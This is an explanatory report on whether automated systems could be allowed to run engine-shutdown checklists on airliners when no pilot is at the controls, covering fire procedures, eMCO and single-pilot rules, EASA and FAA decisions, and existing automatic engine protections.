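# Automated Checklists and Engine Shutdown with No Pilot on the Flight Deck

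## What is being asked, and what does shutting down an engine involve?

Two pilots fly an airliner from its flight deck, or cockpit, and the rules require at least one of them to be at the controls throughout the flight. When equipment fails, they work through a written checklist together. Some aircraft manufacturers would like one pilot to fly part of the cruise alone while the other sleeps, a practice they call extended minimum crew operations (eMCO). No regulator appears to have approved it for airliners. If one does, equipment could fail when no pilot able to act is at the controls, so someone must decide beforehand which checklist steps the aircraft may then take by itself. Shutting down an engine is the hardest step to hand over, because a burning engine has to be shut down, but shutting down the wrong one can leave the aircraft with no thrust.

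Suppose a twin-engine jet is in cruise at night with one pilot on duty and the other, the resting pilot, asleep in a bunk outside the flight deck. The pilot on duty goes to the toilet, leaving both seats empty. A minute later, a bell and red lights signal a fire in the right engine. The autopilot keeps holding height and heading.

Van Drongelen, Karwal and Simons (2024) compared two manufacturers' plans for toilet breaks when one pilot flies alone while the other rests. Their *Report on solutions in relation to breaks due to physiological needs* was written for a study commissioned by EASA, the European Union's aviation safety regulator. One manufacturer would put the toilet inside the flight deck, out of sight of the instruments and with no means of talking to air traffic control, so each routine visit would leave no qualified pilot at the controls. The other would have the lone pilot stay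 seated. A pilot who cannot last until the colleague's rest ends must wake the colleague and wait for sleep inertia, the impaired alertness and judgement that follow waking, to wear off. A pilot who cannot wait that long counts as incapacitated, so this plan can also leave the seat empty.

In *Principles for ‘intelligent assistant’ systems in future flight deck design*, Saunders, Blundell and colleagues (2026) tested a prototype with four pilots in a simulator of an Airbus A330 in cruise. The prototype ran the shutdown checklist for an engine with overheating oil. In some runs the pilot was in the seat when the trouble began, and in others the pilot was out of it. The pilots generally liked having less to do, but they resisted having a machine move the switch that cuts off an engine's fuel unless a pilot confirmed it.

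### Two pilots and their checklists

On a normal flight deck, the pilot flying controls the flight path, while the pilot monitoring reads the checklists and cross-checks the other's actions. This division of labour is more valuable when something fails. One pilot, alone with the prototype in the Cranfield University simulator, complained of having to start a descent before finishing the engine drill. In a crew of two, the pilot flying would have handled the descent while the pilot monitoring ran the drill.

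*Safety Benefits of Electronic Checklists*, a Boeing paper (Boorman, 2001), divides checklists into two kinds by when crews use them. Crews use normal checklists at fixed points in every flight, such as the taxi to the runway, to confirm settings they should already have made. At Detroit in 1987, a crew skipped the taxi checklist, took off without setting the flaps and crashed, killing 156 people. Non-normal checklists are for failures, such as the loss of a hydraulic system, and for unusual situations, such as a landing on water. Pilots read most of these line by line as they act. A few begin with memory items, which the crew perform immediately from memory and then check against the list.

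Newer aircraft show the checklist on a screen. When a fault message appears on a Boeing 777, the electronic checklist places the right non-normal checklist in a queue, and a box marks the next incomplete line. Sensors detect the position of many switches, and a line turns green when its switch reaches the correct position. The US patent *Electronic checklist system* calls such lines closed-loop items. The aircraft cannot sense open-loop items, such as a look out of the window at the wing, so they stay white until a pilot ticks them off with a cursor.

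Boorman lists 15 errors that crews make with paper checklists, among them skipped lines, lost places and wrong switches, and credits the 777's design with preventing or reducing all but one. The design's sensing is limited in an engine shutdown, however, because it registers a switch only after somebody has moved it. If a pilot cuts the fuel to the wrong engine, the checklist line stays white, but the good engine is already running down.

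Crews guard against that with a second person. Linskens, Reitsma and colleagues (2021) explain in *A Novel Automated Electronic Checklist for Non-Normal Event Resolution Tasks* that the word "confirm" on a checklist line requires both pilots to agree aloud before either acts. This is impossible with only one pilot, or none, on the flight deck.

### The engine fire procedure, step by step

The NTSB, the US accident investigator, reproduced the Boeing 767's engine fire checklist in its report on American Airlines flight 383, whose right engine burst and caught fire during the take-off run at Chicago in October 2016. The same checklist covers fire, severe damage and an engine that has torn away from the wing. The crew do the first five items from memory, then read the other 11 lines.

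The crew must know which engine is in trouble before they touch any controls. *Final report on risk assessment for eMCOs and SiPOs* (Zon and Roelen, 2025), another study for EASA, treats noticing that an engine has failed and working out which one as separate tasks. In a fire, the warning gives the crew much of what they need to identify the engine. Each engine on the 767 has two detector loops, and normally both must sense a fire before the warning comes on. Then a bell sounds, a message names the left or right engine, and lights come on in that engine's fire handle and fuel switch. Severe damage without fire is harder to locate. The checklist for it applies when the airframe vibrates and the engine indications are abnormal, and the crew have to use the gauges to trace the vibration to one side. A machine would probably find it easier to pick the right engine in a fire than after mechanical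 damage.

The first memory item is to switch off the autothrottle, the system that moves the thrust levers automatically, so that it cannot push the affected lever forward again. On the 767, this is the only one of the first four items not marked "confirm".

Next the crew pull the affected engine's thrust lever back to idle. The engine still runs, but it produces little thrust and burns less fuel. This also gives the crew a last chance to catch a mistake while it is easy to reverse, because an engine at idle can quickly return to power.

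The third item is to move the fuel control switch to cutoff. This shuts the engine down, according to the NTSB's report on a 2015 engine fire aboard a 777 on the ground. A valve at the wing spar then stops fuel from flowing towards the engine.

The fourth step is pulling the fire handle, which isolates the engine from the rest of the aircraft. A lock normally holds the handle down. The detection system releases the lock on the burning engine's handle, and a pilot can also release either handle with a button. The NTSB's *Aviation Investigation Final Report* on United Airlines flight 328, a 777 that lost a fan blade near Denver in February 2021, lists the effects on that type. Pulling the handle closes the fuel valve at the spar, shuts off the hydraulic supply to the engine's pump, closes an air valve, disconnects the engine's generators and removes power from a valve in the thrust reverser.

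If the fire warning light is still on, the crew rotate the same handle to one side and hold it for a second, which discharges a bottle of extinguishing gas into the engine. If the light is still on after 30 seconds, they rotate the handle the other way to discharge the second bottle.

Even a correct shutdown may leave the fire burning. The crew of flight 328 completed the checklist and discharged both bottles, but the fire continued until they landed, about 19 minutes after the blade broke. The broken blade had wrecked parts of the engine that carried fuel, and a hydraulic valve failed to close when the crew pulled the handle. The warning light went out shortly before landing, probably because heat had damaged the detectors, so an automatic system that relied on the light would have wrongly concluded that the fire was out.

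After the memory items, the crew must get the aircraft down safely on one engine. Under Boeing's 767 flight manual, which the FAA, the US regulator, approved in 2005, the crew start the auxiliary power unit if they can. This small turbine can replace some of the electrical power and compressed air that the dead engine supplied. They then prepare for a landing on one engine. B777 Wiki's *FIRE ENG L, R*, an unofficial copy of the 777 checklist, adds a change to the transponder setting so that the collision-avoidance system warns of traffic without commanding climbs that the aircraft might not be able to make on one engine. It also instructs the crew to plan a landing at the nearest suitable airport.

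The aircraft will nearly always have to descend, since one engine cannot usually hold it at cruising height. Before cutting off the fuel, a crew handling this well will set the healthy engine to maximum continuous thrust, the most it may deliver without a time limit, and arrange the descent with air traffic control. The prototype that Saunders and colleagues tested handled the flight poorly even though it followed its checklist. It left out the thrust setting, and the simulated aircraft began to sink from its assigned height without an arranged descent.

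How quickly the crew must act depends on the failure. When the problem was hot oil and the aircraft had plenty of height, the four pilots wanted to deal with the thrust, the descent and the radio call before securing the engine. A crew has less freedom to delay when there is a fire. The NTSB's *In-Flight Left Engine Fire, American Airlines Flight 1400, McDonnell Douglas DC-9-82* says the crew prolonged a 2007 engine fire by interrupting the emergency checklist for nonessential tasks. On flight 383, by contrast, both pilots were in their seats and acted quickly. The captain called for the checklist about 21 seconds after the engine burst, and the first officer pulled the fire handle roughly eight seconds later.

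### What a pilot can undo

Linskens and colleagues call a step "irreversible" only if it can be undone solely by maintenance staff on the ground. Most of an engine shutdown is reversible by that standard, but the standard is too generous here because a pilot who has stopped the wrong engine needs it back within minutes. The table shows what recovery would involve on a twin-engine aircraft such as the 767. The recovery entries are inferences from how the systems work, and details vary between aircraft types.

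| Step | Can a pilot undo it in flight? | Cost on the wrong engine |
|---|---|---|
| Autothrottle off | Yes, at once | Very little: a pilot has to set the thrust by hand |
| Thrust lever to idle | Yes, within seconds | The good engine gives almost no thrust until somebody moves the lever forward |
| Fuel switch to cutoff | Often, by restarting an undamaged engine, at a cost in time and height | The good engine stops, along with its generator and hydraulic pump, and the aircraft may have no thrust |
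| Fire handle pulled | Usually, but the crew must reconnect the engine's supplies as well as restart it | The same loss, with a longer way back |
| Extinguisher discharged | No | On the 767, one bottle fewer for the engine that is on fire |
| Auxiliary power unit started | Yes | None, as it belongs to neither engine |
| Descent and diversion | In part: the aircraft can turn back, and can climb if it has the thrust | No wrong engine to choose, but a needless diversion costs fuel and time, and an uncoordinated descent may bring the aircraft close to other traffic |

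The extinguisher is the only entry with an unqualified "no". The 767 carries two bottles, and the crew can discharge either one into either engine, so gas used on a healthy engine is no longer available for the fire.

Cutting off the fuel is still the more dangerous mistake. Pilots can restart an engine after a cutoff, and Boeing's 737 checklist for a loss of thrust on both engines relies on this. The crew move both fuel levers to cutoff, then back to idle, and look for a rise in temperature within 30 seconds. But a restart may fail, and the aircraft loses height while the crew try. The danger also depends on the other engine, which may still deliver useful thrust for a while if its oil is hot but will deliver none if it has burst.

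Leaving a faulty engine running also carries risks, which the crew have to weigh against the risks of shutting it down. In the case of high oil temperature, one of the four pilots was ready to overrule the checklist and said, "I'd rather leave that engine running." That is a reasonable decision for a captain who may need the thrust to clear high ground, but a switch sensor cannot make it.

Linskens and colleagues used distinctions like these to decide what to automate. Their checklist moved ordinary switches whose positions were sensed, ran timers and calculated landing distances. The pilot still did every step that carried "confirm", involved a guarded switch or was irreversible. In a simulator test with 12 airline pilots, the automation cut checklist completion time by 31.3% for an electrical failure and 42.0% for a hydraulic one. They did not test an engine fire. Under the same rules,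 the system could switch off the 767's autothrottle and count the 30 seconds, but a person would have to do the remaining memory items. This cautious design saves a busy pilot some work, but with no one on the flight deck, the engine would be left burning.

### Four degrees of delegation

"Letting the aircraft do it" can mean four things. In the mildest, the system advises. It detects the failure and displays the steps, and a pilot carries them out, as with today's electronic checklists.

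A system may instead wait for consent before acting. In the design by Linskens and colleagues, the automation starts its share of the steps only when the pilot presses a button, and the pilot can stop it partway. The pilots who tried the Cranfield prototype asked for a similar button so that they could diagnose the fault and talk to air traffic control before the automation began.

The pilots were given a system that acts unless vetoed. Each step appeared with a countdown of five to ten seconds, and the pilot could interrupt before it ran out. None of the pilots liked the timing. One found that the checklist moved on before there was time to check it, while another pointed out that a long countdown draws the eye away from almost everything else. Intervening was also crude, because it switched the whole system off.

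Finally, a system may act first and report afterwards. When the pilot was out of the seat, the prototype could complete the checklist alone, then display each action and its time. One pilot was happy with this for the shutdown itself: "I want it to tell me after the fact." Another warned that a returning pilot would find the aircraft well into a procedure that a human might not yet have started, and would first have to work out what had happened.

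Delegated authority here means permission for a system to act within stated limits without a person's consent at that moment. It includes systems that act after a countdown and systems that act and then report it, but not those that only give advice or wait for a person to press a start button.

With nobody at the controls, the four degrees shrink to two. If the system only advises or asks for consent, nobody responds and the engine keeps running. If it uses a countdown, nobody is there to stop it, so it becomes an act-and-report system with a delay. Unless someone elsewhere can answer in time, the designer has to choose between a system that waits and one that acts and reports afterwards. That choice can differ from step to step. An aircraft could be allowed to bring a thrust lever to idle but not to touch the fuel controls. Splitting a checklist has a drawback, however. One of the four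 pilots disliked taking over from the prototype with "half a drill" done and no clear sign of when to step in.

### When no able pilot is at the controls

An unattended period is any time when no pilot able to act is at the controls. The simplest example is a toilet break. The pilot is awake, healthy and nearby, chose when to leave, and will hear an alarm if the designers provide one. The aircraft was also working properly when the pilot left.

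Incapacitation, a pilot's partial or complete loss of the ability to do the job, can come without notice and has no known end. The pilot may still be in the seat, so the system must first establish that nobody is in charge, and a confused pilot may be harder to recognise than an unconscious one. Zon and Roelen add that something must stop an incapacitated pilot from interfering with the controls. If the system acted on a false alarm, it would take control away from a pilot who is well.

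In eMCO, one pilot is supposed to fly while the other sleeps, so the aircraft should still be attended. If the pilot on duty is absent or ill, the sleeping pilot is there to take over, but first needs time to wake, recover from sleep inertia and understand the situation. Under single-pilot operations (SiPO), the proposal to carry only one pilot for the whole flight, there is no second pilot to take over, so an incapacitation could leave the aircraft unattended all the way to the runway.

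The problem is almost the opposite on the ground. A stationary aircraft needs no thrust, so shutting down the wrong engine does little harm, and the danger comes from an engine left running. On flight 383, the crew shut down the burning right engine after the aborted take-off, but the left one was still running when passengers began to leave. Its exhaust knocked one of them over, causing the only serious injury. The NTSB partly blamed the 767's checklist, which did not distinguish between fires in the air and on the ground. An automatic shutdown that works well on the ground is therefore weak evidence for allowing one in cruise.

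Aircraft that fly with nobody aboard are a separate case. They were designed without a pilot in the seat to rely on, and a ground operator (a person on the ground who supports, supervises or can control the aircraft) may have charge of the flight from the start. Giving up an engine, or even the whole aircraft, puts no passengers at risk. Flights by these aircraft can demonstrate that a machine is able to carry out a shutdown, but not that the practice would be safe enough for an airliner.

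The question of delegated shutdown mainly arises when a passenger jet is in cruise and its only pilot on duty is briefly away or incapacitated while a colleague sleeps. If the pilot is incapacitated, Zon and Roelen want the automatic flight system to keep the aircraft under safe control until the resting pilot can take over. If an engine fails, they expect the aircraft to prompt the pilot through each step. An engine fire during an unattended period combines the two situations, and no pilot is there to follow the prompts.

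## What do the rules require, and who wants to change them?

No airline could lawfully leave the flight deck without a pilot in flight today. European and US rules both require two pilots on an airliner, and the European rules also forbid leaving the controls without a qualified pilot. These staffing rules do not cover who or what may move a fuel switch. Airlines would still have to keep a pilot in the seat even if a manufacturer won approval for an automatic engine shutdown. If a regulator let a lone pilot go to the toilet, an automatic response to a fire during that absence would still need separate approval.

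### The rules in force

The most direct obstacle is CAT.OP.MPA.210, a paragraph of the EU's air operations regulation. It requires pilots on duty to stay alert and to be at their stations for take-off and landing. During the rest of the flight, they may leave only for a task connected with the operation or for "physiological needs", and only if "at least one suitably qualified pilot remains at the controls", in the wording that van Drongelen and colleagues quote. This condition applies at all times, so leaving the controls without a qualified pilot for even five minutes would break it.

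ORO.FC.200 requires at least two pilots for flights at night or under instrument flight rules in any jet, and in any turboprop with more than nine passenger seats. Airliners cruise under instrument flight rules even in daylight, so in practice the requirement covers them all. In its terms of reference for changing these rules, *Introduction of extended minimum-crew operations (eMCO)*, EASA interprets the requirement strictly, taking two pilots on duty at their station to mean two pilots at the controls.

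CS 25.1523, part of the design standards for large aeroplanes, does not specify a number of crew members. It requires the manufacturer to show that its proposed minimum crew is sufficient for safe operation. Roelen and van Droogenbroeck (2025), in *D-8 Report on the preliminary safety risk identification for SiPOs*, worked out that a single pilot would have to control the flight path, avoid collisions, navigate, communicate, run the engines and systems and make the command decisions, in every phase of flight and with the necessary controls in reach. Several small jets have passed a similar test for one pilot under the rules for smaller aircraft. One of them, the HondaJet, may fly with one pilot only if its autopilot is working. Every airliner in regular service is certified for at least two pilots, so even if the EU deleted ORO.FC.200, an Airbus A350 would still need two until its manufacturer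 had shown that one was sufficient.

One reason for treating airliners more strictly, according to Roelen and van Droogenbroeck, is that a large aeroplane can carry ten to a hundred times as many passengers as a small one, so a crash can kill far more people.

European rules already let one pilot fly while the other sleeps, within narrow limits. A pilot who is unexpectedly tired may nap in the seat for up to 45 minutes, a practice called controlled rest. Under EASA's guidance, that pilot then waits another 20 minutes before taking control. Zon and Roelen expect an eMCO period to last 120 to 150 minutes, and the sleeping pilot would be in a bunk instead of the next seat. On long flights today, airlines carry extra pilots so that two can stay on the flight deck while the others sleep.

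US airlines operate under Part 121 of the federal aviation regulations, which also requires at least two pilots. Its rule on crew stations similarly lets pilots leave their stations for operational duties and physiological needs. A pilot may leave to rest during cruise only if another qualified pilot takes over, which is impossible with a crew of two. The FAA does not accept naps in the seat either, according to Aviation Week's *Single-Pilot Operations Are Under Increased Scrutiny* (about 2023). The FAA's guidance allows sleep in flight only if the crew has enough extra pilots to keep two on the flight deck.

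All of these rules assume a commander. Annex 2, the rules of the air issued by the United Nations aviation agency ICAO, gives the pilot in command final authority over the aircraft. Commanders who go to rest hand the conduct of the flight to another qualified pilot, and the rules have no provision for handing it to an automated system. A commander might exercise authority in advance by agreeing, before leaving the seat, that the aircraft may shut down a burning engine, but no regulator is known to have accepted that reading.

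eMCO also creates a conflict for a sleeping commander. An engine failure would wake the person with the final say, whom the procedure would then bar from decisions until sleep inertia had passed. Pilots who tried such a procedure in a simulator for the EASA study thought it unrealistic to expect a commander to sit and wait.

The latest European guidance advises against leaving even one healthy pilot alone on the flight deck. EASA's *Minimum Cockpit Occupancy* (2026), a safety bulletin issued in May, recommends that two authorised people be there throughout the flight, at least one of them a pilot at the controls. EASA first gave this advice in 2015, after a Germanwings co-pilot locked out the captain and deliberately crashed the aircraft. A year later it left the choice to airlines. It has now returned to its original advice, citing events including a 2024 Lufthansa flight on which the co-pilot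 became incapacitated while the captain was out.

The second person can be a cabin crew member, who works the door, watches for trouble and raises the alarm. Only a qualified flight crew member may sit in a pilot's seat, so a cabin crew member could not run an engine checklist. Airlines do not have to follow the bulletin. National authorities may accept an airline's decision not to if a documented risk assessment shows that the alternative is at least as safe as having two people present. The assessment may take cockpit automation into account.

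### What each absence would break

The table applies the European rules to the situations at issue. Its interpretations are inferences from the rules' wording, since no regulator has decided most of these cases.

| Situation | Rule it would break |
|---|---|
| One pilot in the toilet, the other at the controls | None. This is an ordinary toilet break today |
| eMCO as planned: one pilot in a bunk, the other at the controls | ORO.FC.200, as EASA reads it, and the duty in CAT.OP.MPA.210 to stay at the station |
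| Lone pilot in the toilet, colleague asleep in the bunk | Also the condition in CAT.OP.MPA.210 that a qualified pilot remain at the controls |
| Lone pilot falls asleep in the seat | Also the duty in CAT.OP.MPA.210 to stay alert |
| Lone pilot collapses | No further rule that the pilot could have obeyed. The breach was in leaving one pilot alone on duty |
| SiPO on an airliner | ORO.FC.200 from the start of the flight, and CAT.OP.MPA.210 whenever the pilot leaves the controls |
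| Parked with an engine running | None of these rules clearly applies |

Changing ORO.FC.200 would therefore not be enough to permit the toilet break. A regulator could allow a crew of one in cruise and still require that pilot to stay at the controls.

The rules are less clear for a parked aircraft. CAT.OP.MPA.210 covers phases of flight, and EASA's bulletin excludes ground operations, including taxiing, towing and de-icing. Other parts of the EU regulation require a qualified pilot at the controls of a helicopter whose rotor is turning under power for flight, and a pilot or other trained person at the controls of a taxiing aeroplane. The regulation appears to have no equivalent for a stationary aeroplane with an engine running. Airlines' own manuals, airport rules and maintenance procedures cover that case instead, and trained engineers routinely run engines with no pilot aboard. Crewing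 rules would be less of an obstacle to an automatic shutdown on a parked aircraft than in cruise.

### Two plans for the lone pilot's toilet break

By December 2023, van Drongelen and colleagues had information from two unnamed manufacturers. They considered the manufacturers' ideas quite similar, but the plans differ on whether the pilot seats may ever be empty.

The researchers pieced together the plan for a toilet inside the flight deck from several discussions. The lone pilot's shift would last about two hours, so one five-minute visit per shift would leave the controls unattended for about 4% of the time. The pilot would at least stay behind the locked door, a few steps from the seat, but couldn't see the instruments from the toilet, so any warning of an engine fire would have to reach them some other way.

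The other manufacturer wants the lone pilot to stay seated. Under the written plans it supplied, pilots would use the toilet when they changed over and keep food and water at the seat. The other pilot's rest would last no more than two and a half hours, partly to keep the wait tolerable for the pilot at the controls, although the manufacturer said this could change.

Under this plan, a pilot who needs the toilet and cannot wait for the woken colleague to recover counts as incapacitated. This is partly logical because an eMCO aircraft must be able to cope with an incapacitated pilot anyway, but it puts an everyday need in the same category as a heart attack. Healthy pilots in the researchers' survey went a little more than two hours on average between toilet breaks, so they concluded that some eMCO periods would inevitably end early. A safety case that counted only medical emergencies would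 badly underestimate how often the aircraft had to fly without a pilot at the controls. The plan also gives pilots a reason to delay going to the toilet, and the researchers cite studies in which a strong urge to urinate slowed reactions and impaired working memory.

Zon and Roelen later concluded that the lone pilot must keep the lap belt fastened throughout in case of turbulence, and so cannot leave the seat to use the toilet or stretch. That conflicts with the plan for a toilet inside the flight deck and with Airbus's published aims for eMCO, which include "a safe lavatory break" on long flights. EASA had asked for a solution in its terms of reference, without specifying one. As van Drongelen and colleagues describe them, neither manufacturer's plan covers what the aircraft would do if an engine caught fire while the pilot was in the toilet.

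### EASA's verdict

EASA commissioned its study to find out whether one pilot in cruise could be as safe as two. In June 2025 Zon and Roelen concluded that nobody could currently demonstrate this. EASA accepted the conclusion, noting that it applied to current cockpit designs and was subject to the limits of the research.

The regulator named five concerns. The first was pilot incapacitation, which the available devices detect less reliably than a second pilot does, especially when the pilot is confused or drowsy but still conscious. The second was fatigue, because pilots left alone in the simulator grew bored and tired, and cabin crew might check on them too late to catch it. The third was sleep inertia, the grogginess after waking, which can last up to 35 minutes. The researchers could not establish which decisions a newly woken pilot can safely make. The fourth was the loss of cross-checking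 between pilots, for which they found no technical or procedural substitute. The fifth was that a pilot flying alone may have to leave the flight deck unattended to use the toilet.

For an engine shutdown, the missing cross-check is the most serious of these. Zon and Roelen assume that any engine failure ends the eMCO period and brings the sleeping pilot back. Until that pilot is ready, they want a system or procedure to take over the checking. They think a system could do this for some predictable tasks but not for every decision. Checking that the fuel switch matches the engine with the fire warning looks predictable enough, but deciding whether to keep an engine with hot oil running does not.

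The study has a large gap, however. Manufacturers told the researchers that eMCO aircraft would monitor the pilot, but did not explain what the systems would consist of or how well they would work. They also withheld details of the systems that would help pilots hand over to each other, so Zon and Roelen could not estimate how much either kind of system would help. The study does not show that eMCO is unsafe, and a manufacturer could fairly object that the researchers judged a future aircraft by today's flight deck. But the manufacturers had the missing evidence, and those who want to remove a pilot have to make the case for doing so.

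SiPO fared worse. Roelen and van Droogenbroeck concluded that the aircraft would have to be able to fly itself if the pilot became incapacitated, including choosing an airport and landing there. Such an aircraft would surely also need some authority over a failed engine, because an engine could fail while the pilot was incapacitated.

### Where the rulemaking stands

EASA's project to permit eMCO is rulemaking task RMT.0739. Its original terms of reference, written shortly before 2024, covered changes to the rules on operations, pilot licensing and air traffic control. Only aircraft certified for eMCO would qualify, and their automation would have to manage failures and detect an incapacitated pilot. The crew could return to two-pilot operation at any time unless a pilot was incapacitated. EASA planned to publish special design conditions for these aircraft in early 2024.

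In January 2025 EASA delayed its decision from 2027 to 2030, as Goytia (2025) reported in *EASA Delays Reduced-Crew Operations Decision to 2030*. The study's conclusion followed that June. EASA's *European Plan for Aviation Safety (EPAS)* (2026) lists the task as on hold at 31 October 2025, under a new title about "advanced flight deck technologies (smart cockpits)" that no longer mentions smaller crews. The task would have to restart before EASA could decide, so the 2030 date should not be taken as a forecast.

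EASA has not permanently ruled out eMCO. It wants manufacturers to introduce the new technology in aircraft with two pilots and gather evidence there. A flight deck that reduces workload, monitors the crew's alertness and deals with security threats might later support new ways of operating. The EU is also seeking systems that a single pilot could control without a human co-pilot on board, through the CORDIS research call *Next generation aircraft autonomy technologies for cockpit / pilot assistance applications*. The work stops at laboratory validation, well short of a certified product.

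ICAO does not appear to have adopted a standard for eMCO. In its terms of reference, EASA mentions only that it would follow, and perhaps contribute to, any future ICAO work. The United States still requires airlines to fly with at least two pilots. Industry sources told Aviation Week in about 2023 that substantial work on smaller crews was not a near-term FAA priority. Some US airlines have also accepted contractual limits. United's agreement with its pilots used to require only two of them on the aircraft. It now requires two on the flight deck, and a change in the law would not release United from that agreement.

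### The arguments for and against

Airbus and the French business jet maker Dassault applied to EASA between 2019 and 2022 for approval of eMCO, according to Travel Tomorrow. Airbus argues that new technology would let crews organise their time on the flight deck better during the cruise. Letting pilots sleep also has a reasonable safety argument behind it. Bertrand de Courville, a safety consultant and former Air France captain, told Aviation Week that rest in flight helps pilots be in good shape for the approach and landing, though he was defending short naps in the seat rather than two hours in a bunk.

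Jason Ambrosi, president of the US pilots' union ALPA, sees "no safety argument" for leaving a single pilot on duty. The union instead proposes carrying more pilots, so that some can rest properly while two remain on duty. Zon and Roelen accept that eMCO would give pilots more opportunities to sleep, but they could not tell whether crews would be less tired overall, and the pilot left at the controls may become more tired.

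The international pilots' federation IFALPA and its European counterpart also say commercial interests are the real reason for the pressure to cut crews, according to Aviationline's *Single-pilot concept stalls on safety grounds for now*. In their economic analysis, however, Zon and Roelen expect no savings under the present limits on pilots' working hours. Savings become possible if regulators also let two pilots fly routes that now need three or four. Airbus had smaller crews in mind when it offered FedEx an A350 freighter in 2022. Documents seen by Aviation Week described one pilot on the flight deck in cruise, which could reduce the need for relief pilots on long flights.

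ALPA fears that eMCO would be a step towards SiPO. Airbus replied that its studies assumed at least two operating pilots on every flight. But the FedEx documents also described an A321 freighter that would start with two pilots and be approved for one later, with service planned by 2030. Aviation Week could not determine whether Airbus had dropped the idea or only set it aside. The union's fear is therefore reasonable, although a regulator could approve eMCO and still refuse SiPO.

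Suppliers have been more open about replacing the pilot's part in a checklist. Yannick Assouad of the avionics company Thales told Aviation Week that a flight management system could store every imaginable failure and its procedure, and could then become an assistant that works with "no pilot [activation]". This is close to delegated authority over checklists, but Assouad was describing what the function might become. Thales was offering it as something pilots must choose to use, which leaves them in charge.

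Boeing's chief pilot, Craig Bomben, was more cautious. Boeing had been testing individual failures with a crew of one, and he gave the example of a lone pilot who has a seizure and disconnects the autopilot. "Now you have an airplane that is not being flown," he said. He added that a jammed control can require both pilots. An aircraft designed from the start for one pilot at the controls might avoid these problems, and Airbus's aims for eMCO include managing incapacitation and making the aircraft more resilient. But Dubois, in *Single-Pilot Operations Run Out Of Steam In Europe*, expects advanced automation projects such as Airbus's DragonFly to stay in research for the coming years without regulatory support.

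The medical objection is that aerospace doctors cannot screen out the pilots who will collapse. Zon and Roelen report that more than half of all incapacitations could not have been predicted by periodic medical examinations. Roelen and van Droogenbroeck cite US accident data from 1980 to 1989. In charter and similar flights, 32 incapacitations led to 32 deaths, all of them in single-pilot operations. In the 51 incapacitations on scheduled airline flights, the other pilot recovered the aircraft safely.

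EASA replies partly that incapacitation remains very unlikely. Its terms of reference for eMCO also called for extra mental health screening and support. The older figures are a strong argument against SiPO but a weaker one against eMCO, which keeps a second pilot on board. The problem for eMCO is the delay while that pilot wakes up. Sensors could raise the alarm sooner, but answering the medical objection this way makes the labour objection harder to meet. Zon and Roelen expect pilots to reject devices that record the heart or brain, and current cameras and eye trackers do not match a colleague's judgement.

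Security risks are harder to address with technology. A lone pilot could crash the aircraft deliberately, and Bomben thought this risk seemed to conflict with having only one trained pilot on the flight deck. Seating a cabin crew member there for the whole eMCO period would meet EASA's new recommendation, but it would take someone out of the cabin for two hours or more, and many cargo flights carry no cabin crew. Other unions have joined the pilots on these issues. ITF's *Aviation workers unite to keep two pilots on every flight* announced that the transport workers' federation would bring cabin crew, controllers and engineers into the campaign "Safety Starts with 2".

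Under EASA's plan, new technology can be proven in normal two-pilot flights. For a shutdown system, this would allow years of comparison between the system's proposals and the crew's actions, with pilots there to catch its mistakes. Manufacturers could rightly object that such flights will never show how the system performs with both seats empty, but a system whose proposals often differed from what good crews did could be rejected before anyone depended on it.

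### What the Citation exemptions show about conditions

Approval for eMCO would come with conditions on training, fatigue and when a pilot may be alone. A recent US decision on much smaller jets shows how such conditions can fail.

Some models of the Cessna Citation business jet have certificates that require two pilots. In 1984 the FAA granted the first exemption allowing one pilot to fly them. It told worried commenters that no data specifically showed flying with one pilot to be less safe, and it expected the exemption to produce useful data. Later it granted exemptions to training providers, which trained pilots, checked them and signed their logbooks.

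The FAA ended its single-pilot training exemptions in late September 2026. Its *Notice of Policy Change and Rescission of Single-Pilot Training Exemptions* (2026) describes a review that began in 2024. Investigators found incomplete records, training in ground devices that should have taken place in flight, and improper checks, some with falsified records. The FAA had withdrawn or refused to extend the exemption for 13 of the 14 providers in one category because they broke its conditions or did not answer the agency's questions.

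The FAA also reviewed 18 years of accidents and found that Citations certified for two pilots but flown by one had about twice the accident rate of Citations approved for and flown by one. This suggests that removing a pilot from a flight deck designed for two is riskier than flying an aircraft approved for one, which matters for any plan to use existing airliners for eMCO. Differences in age, equipment or training could also explain some of the gap. The comparison does not measure the value of a second pilot, because both groups flew with one.

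Operators dispute the figures. The FAA counted accidents per aircraft instead of per hour flown, which could distort the comparison if one group flies more than the other. AVweb's *Pilot Groups Seek 90-Day Pause on Citation Exemptions* reports that two groups representing operators complained that the FAA had not released the underlying data. They said this made it hard to tell which operators had followed the rules, and asked for relief for those that had while the agency reviewed its findings.

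The failure of 13 of the 14 providers is weak evidence of how airlines would behave, because the providers held the exemptions but had no continuing connection with the pilots who used them. A pilot might not know that an exemption had ended. The FAA distinguishes these exemptions from those held by airlines, which remain responsible for their pilots. EASA was considering a specific approval for each eMCO operator, which would avoid the weakness in the providers' exemptions.

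It is more worrying that the problem took so long to discover, since the FAA had been granting these exemptions for about 40 years before its review and pilots were using them on ordinary flights. An engine fire during a toilet break would be so rare that an airline could neglect the exemption's conditions for years without an accident exposing the neglect. A regulator would therefore have to inspect training and equipment regularly rather than rely on a clean accident record.

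In October, FAA administrator Bryan Bedford said he was open to proposals for extra training and modified aircraft that would allow single-pilot Citation flights, according to AVweb's *Bedford Open to New Citation Single-Pilot Path*. He would apply the same test that EASA applies to eMCO: "Can we find an alternative that will give us an equivalent level of safety?"

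## Where may machines already stop an engine without a person's consent?

Airliners in service can already shut down an engine in flight without anyone's consent, but only to stop a turbine from bursting. Another automatic function cuts the fuel to an engine that produces too much thrust on the ground. Neither function responds to a fire warning, and no airliner in service appears to shut down a burning main engine automatically in flight. Some smaller aircraft can land themselves and then stop their engines, and merchant ships cross oceans with nobody in the engine room at night. Regulators accepted these functions for reasons that mostly do not apply to an engine fire in cruise.

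### Turbines about to burst

Every modern airliner engine has its own computer, the electronic engine controller, which adjusts the fuel to match the position of the thrust lever. It also keeps the engine within its limits, and some controllers can shut the engine down.

On 4 November 2010, an engine on a Qantas Airbus A380 burst shortly after take-off from Singapore. EASA said in *Airworthiness Directive 2010-0262* (2010), an order to modify engines of this type, that an oil fire inside the engine may have broken the arm joining a turbine disc to its shaft. Hot gas spins this disc, which drives a compressor through the shaft. Once the disc broke free, it no longer had a compressor to drive, so it sped up until it flew apart. ATSB (2010), the Australian accident investigator, found that the engine had not behaved as Rolls-Royce had predicted from its modelling and its experience with related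 engines.

Rolls-Royce responded with new controller software that arms when the temperature of the cooling air in front of or behind the turbine changes at a set rate, which suggests a fire inside the engine. If the compressor then slows abnormally fast, the shaft has probably broken or the disc has come off, so the controller instantly cuts the fuel, opens the valves that release air from the engine and closes the movable vanes in the compressor. The crew learns of the shaft failure only afterwards, from a message.

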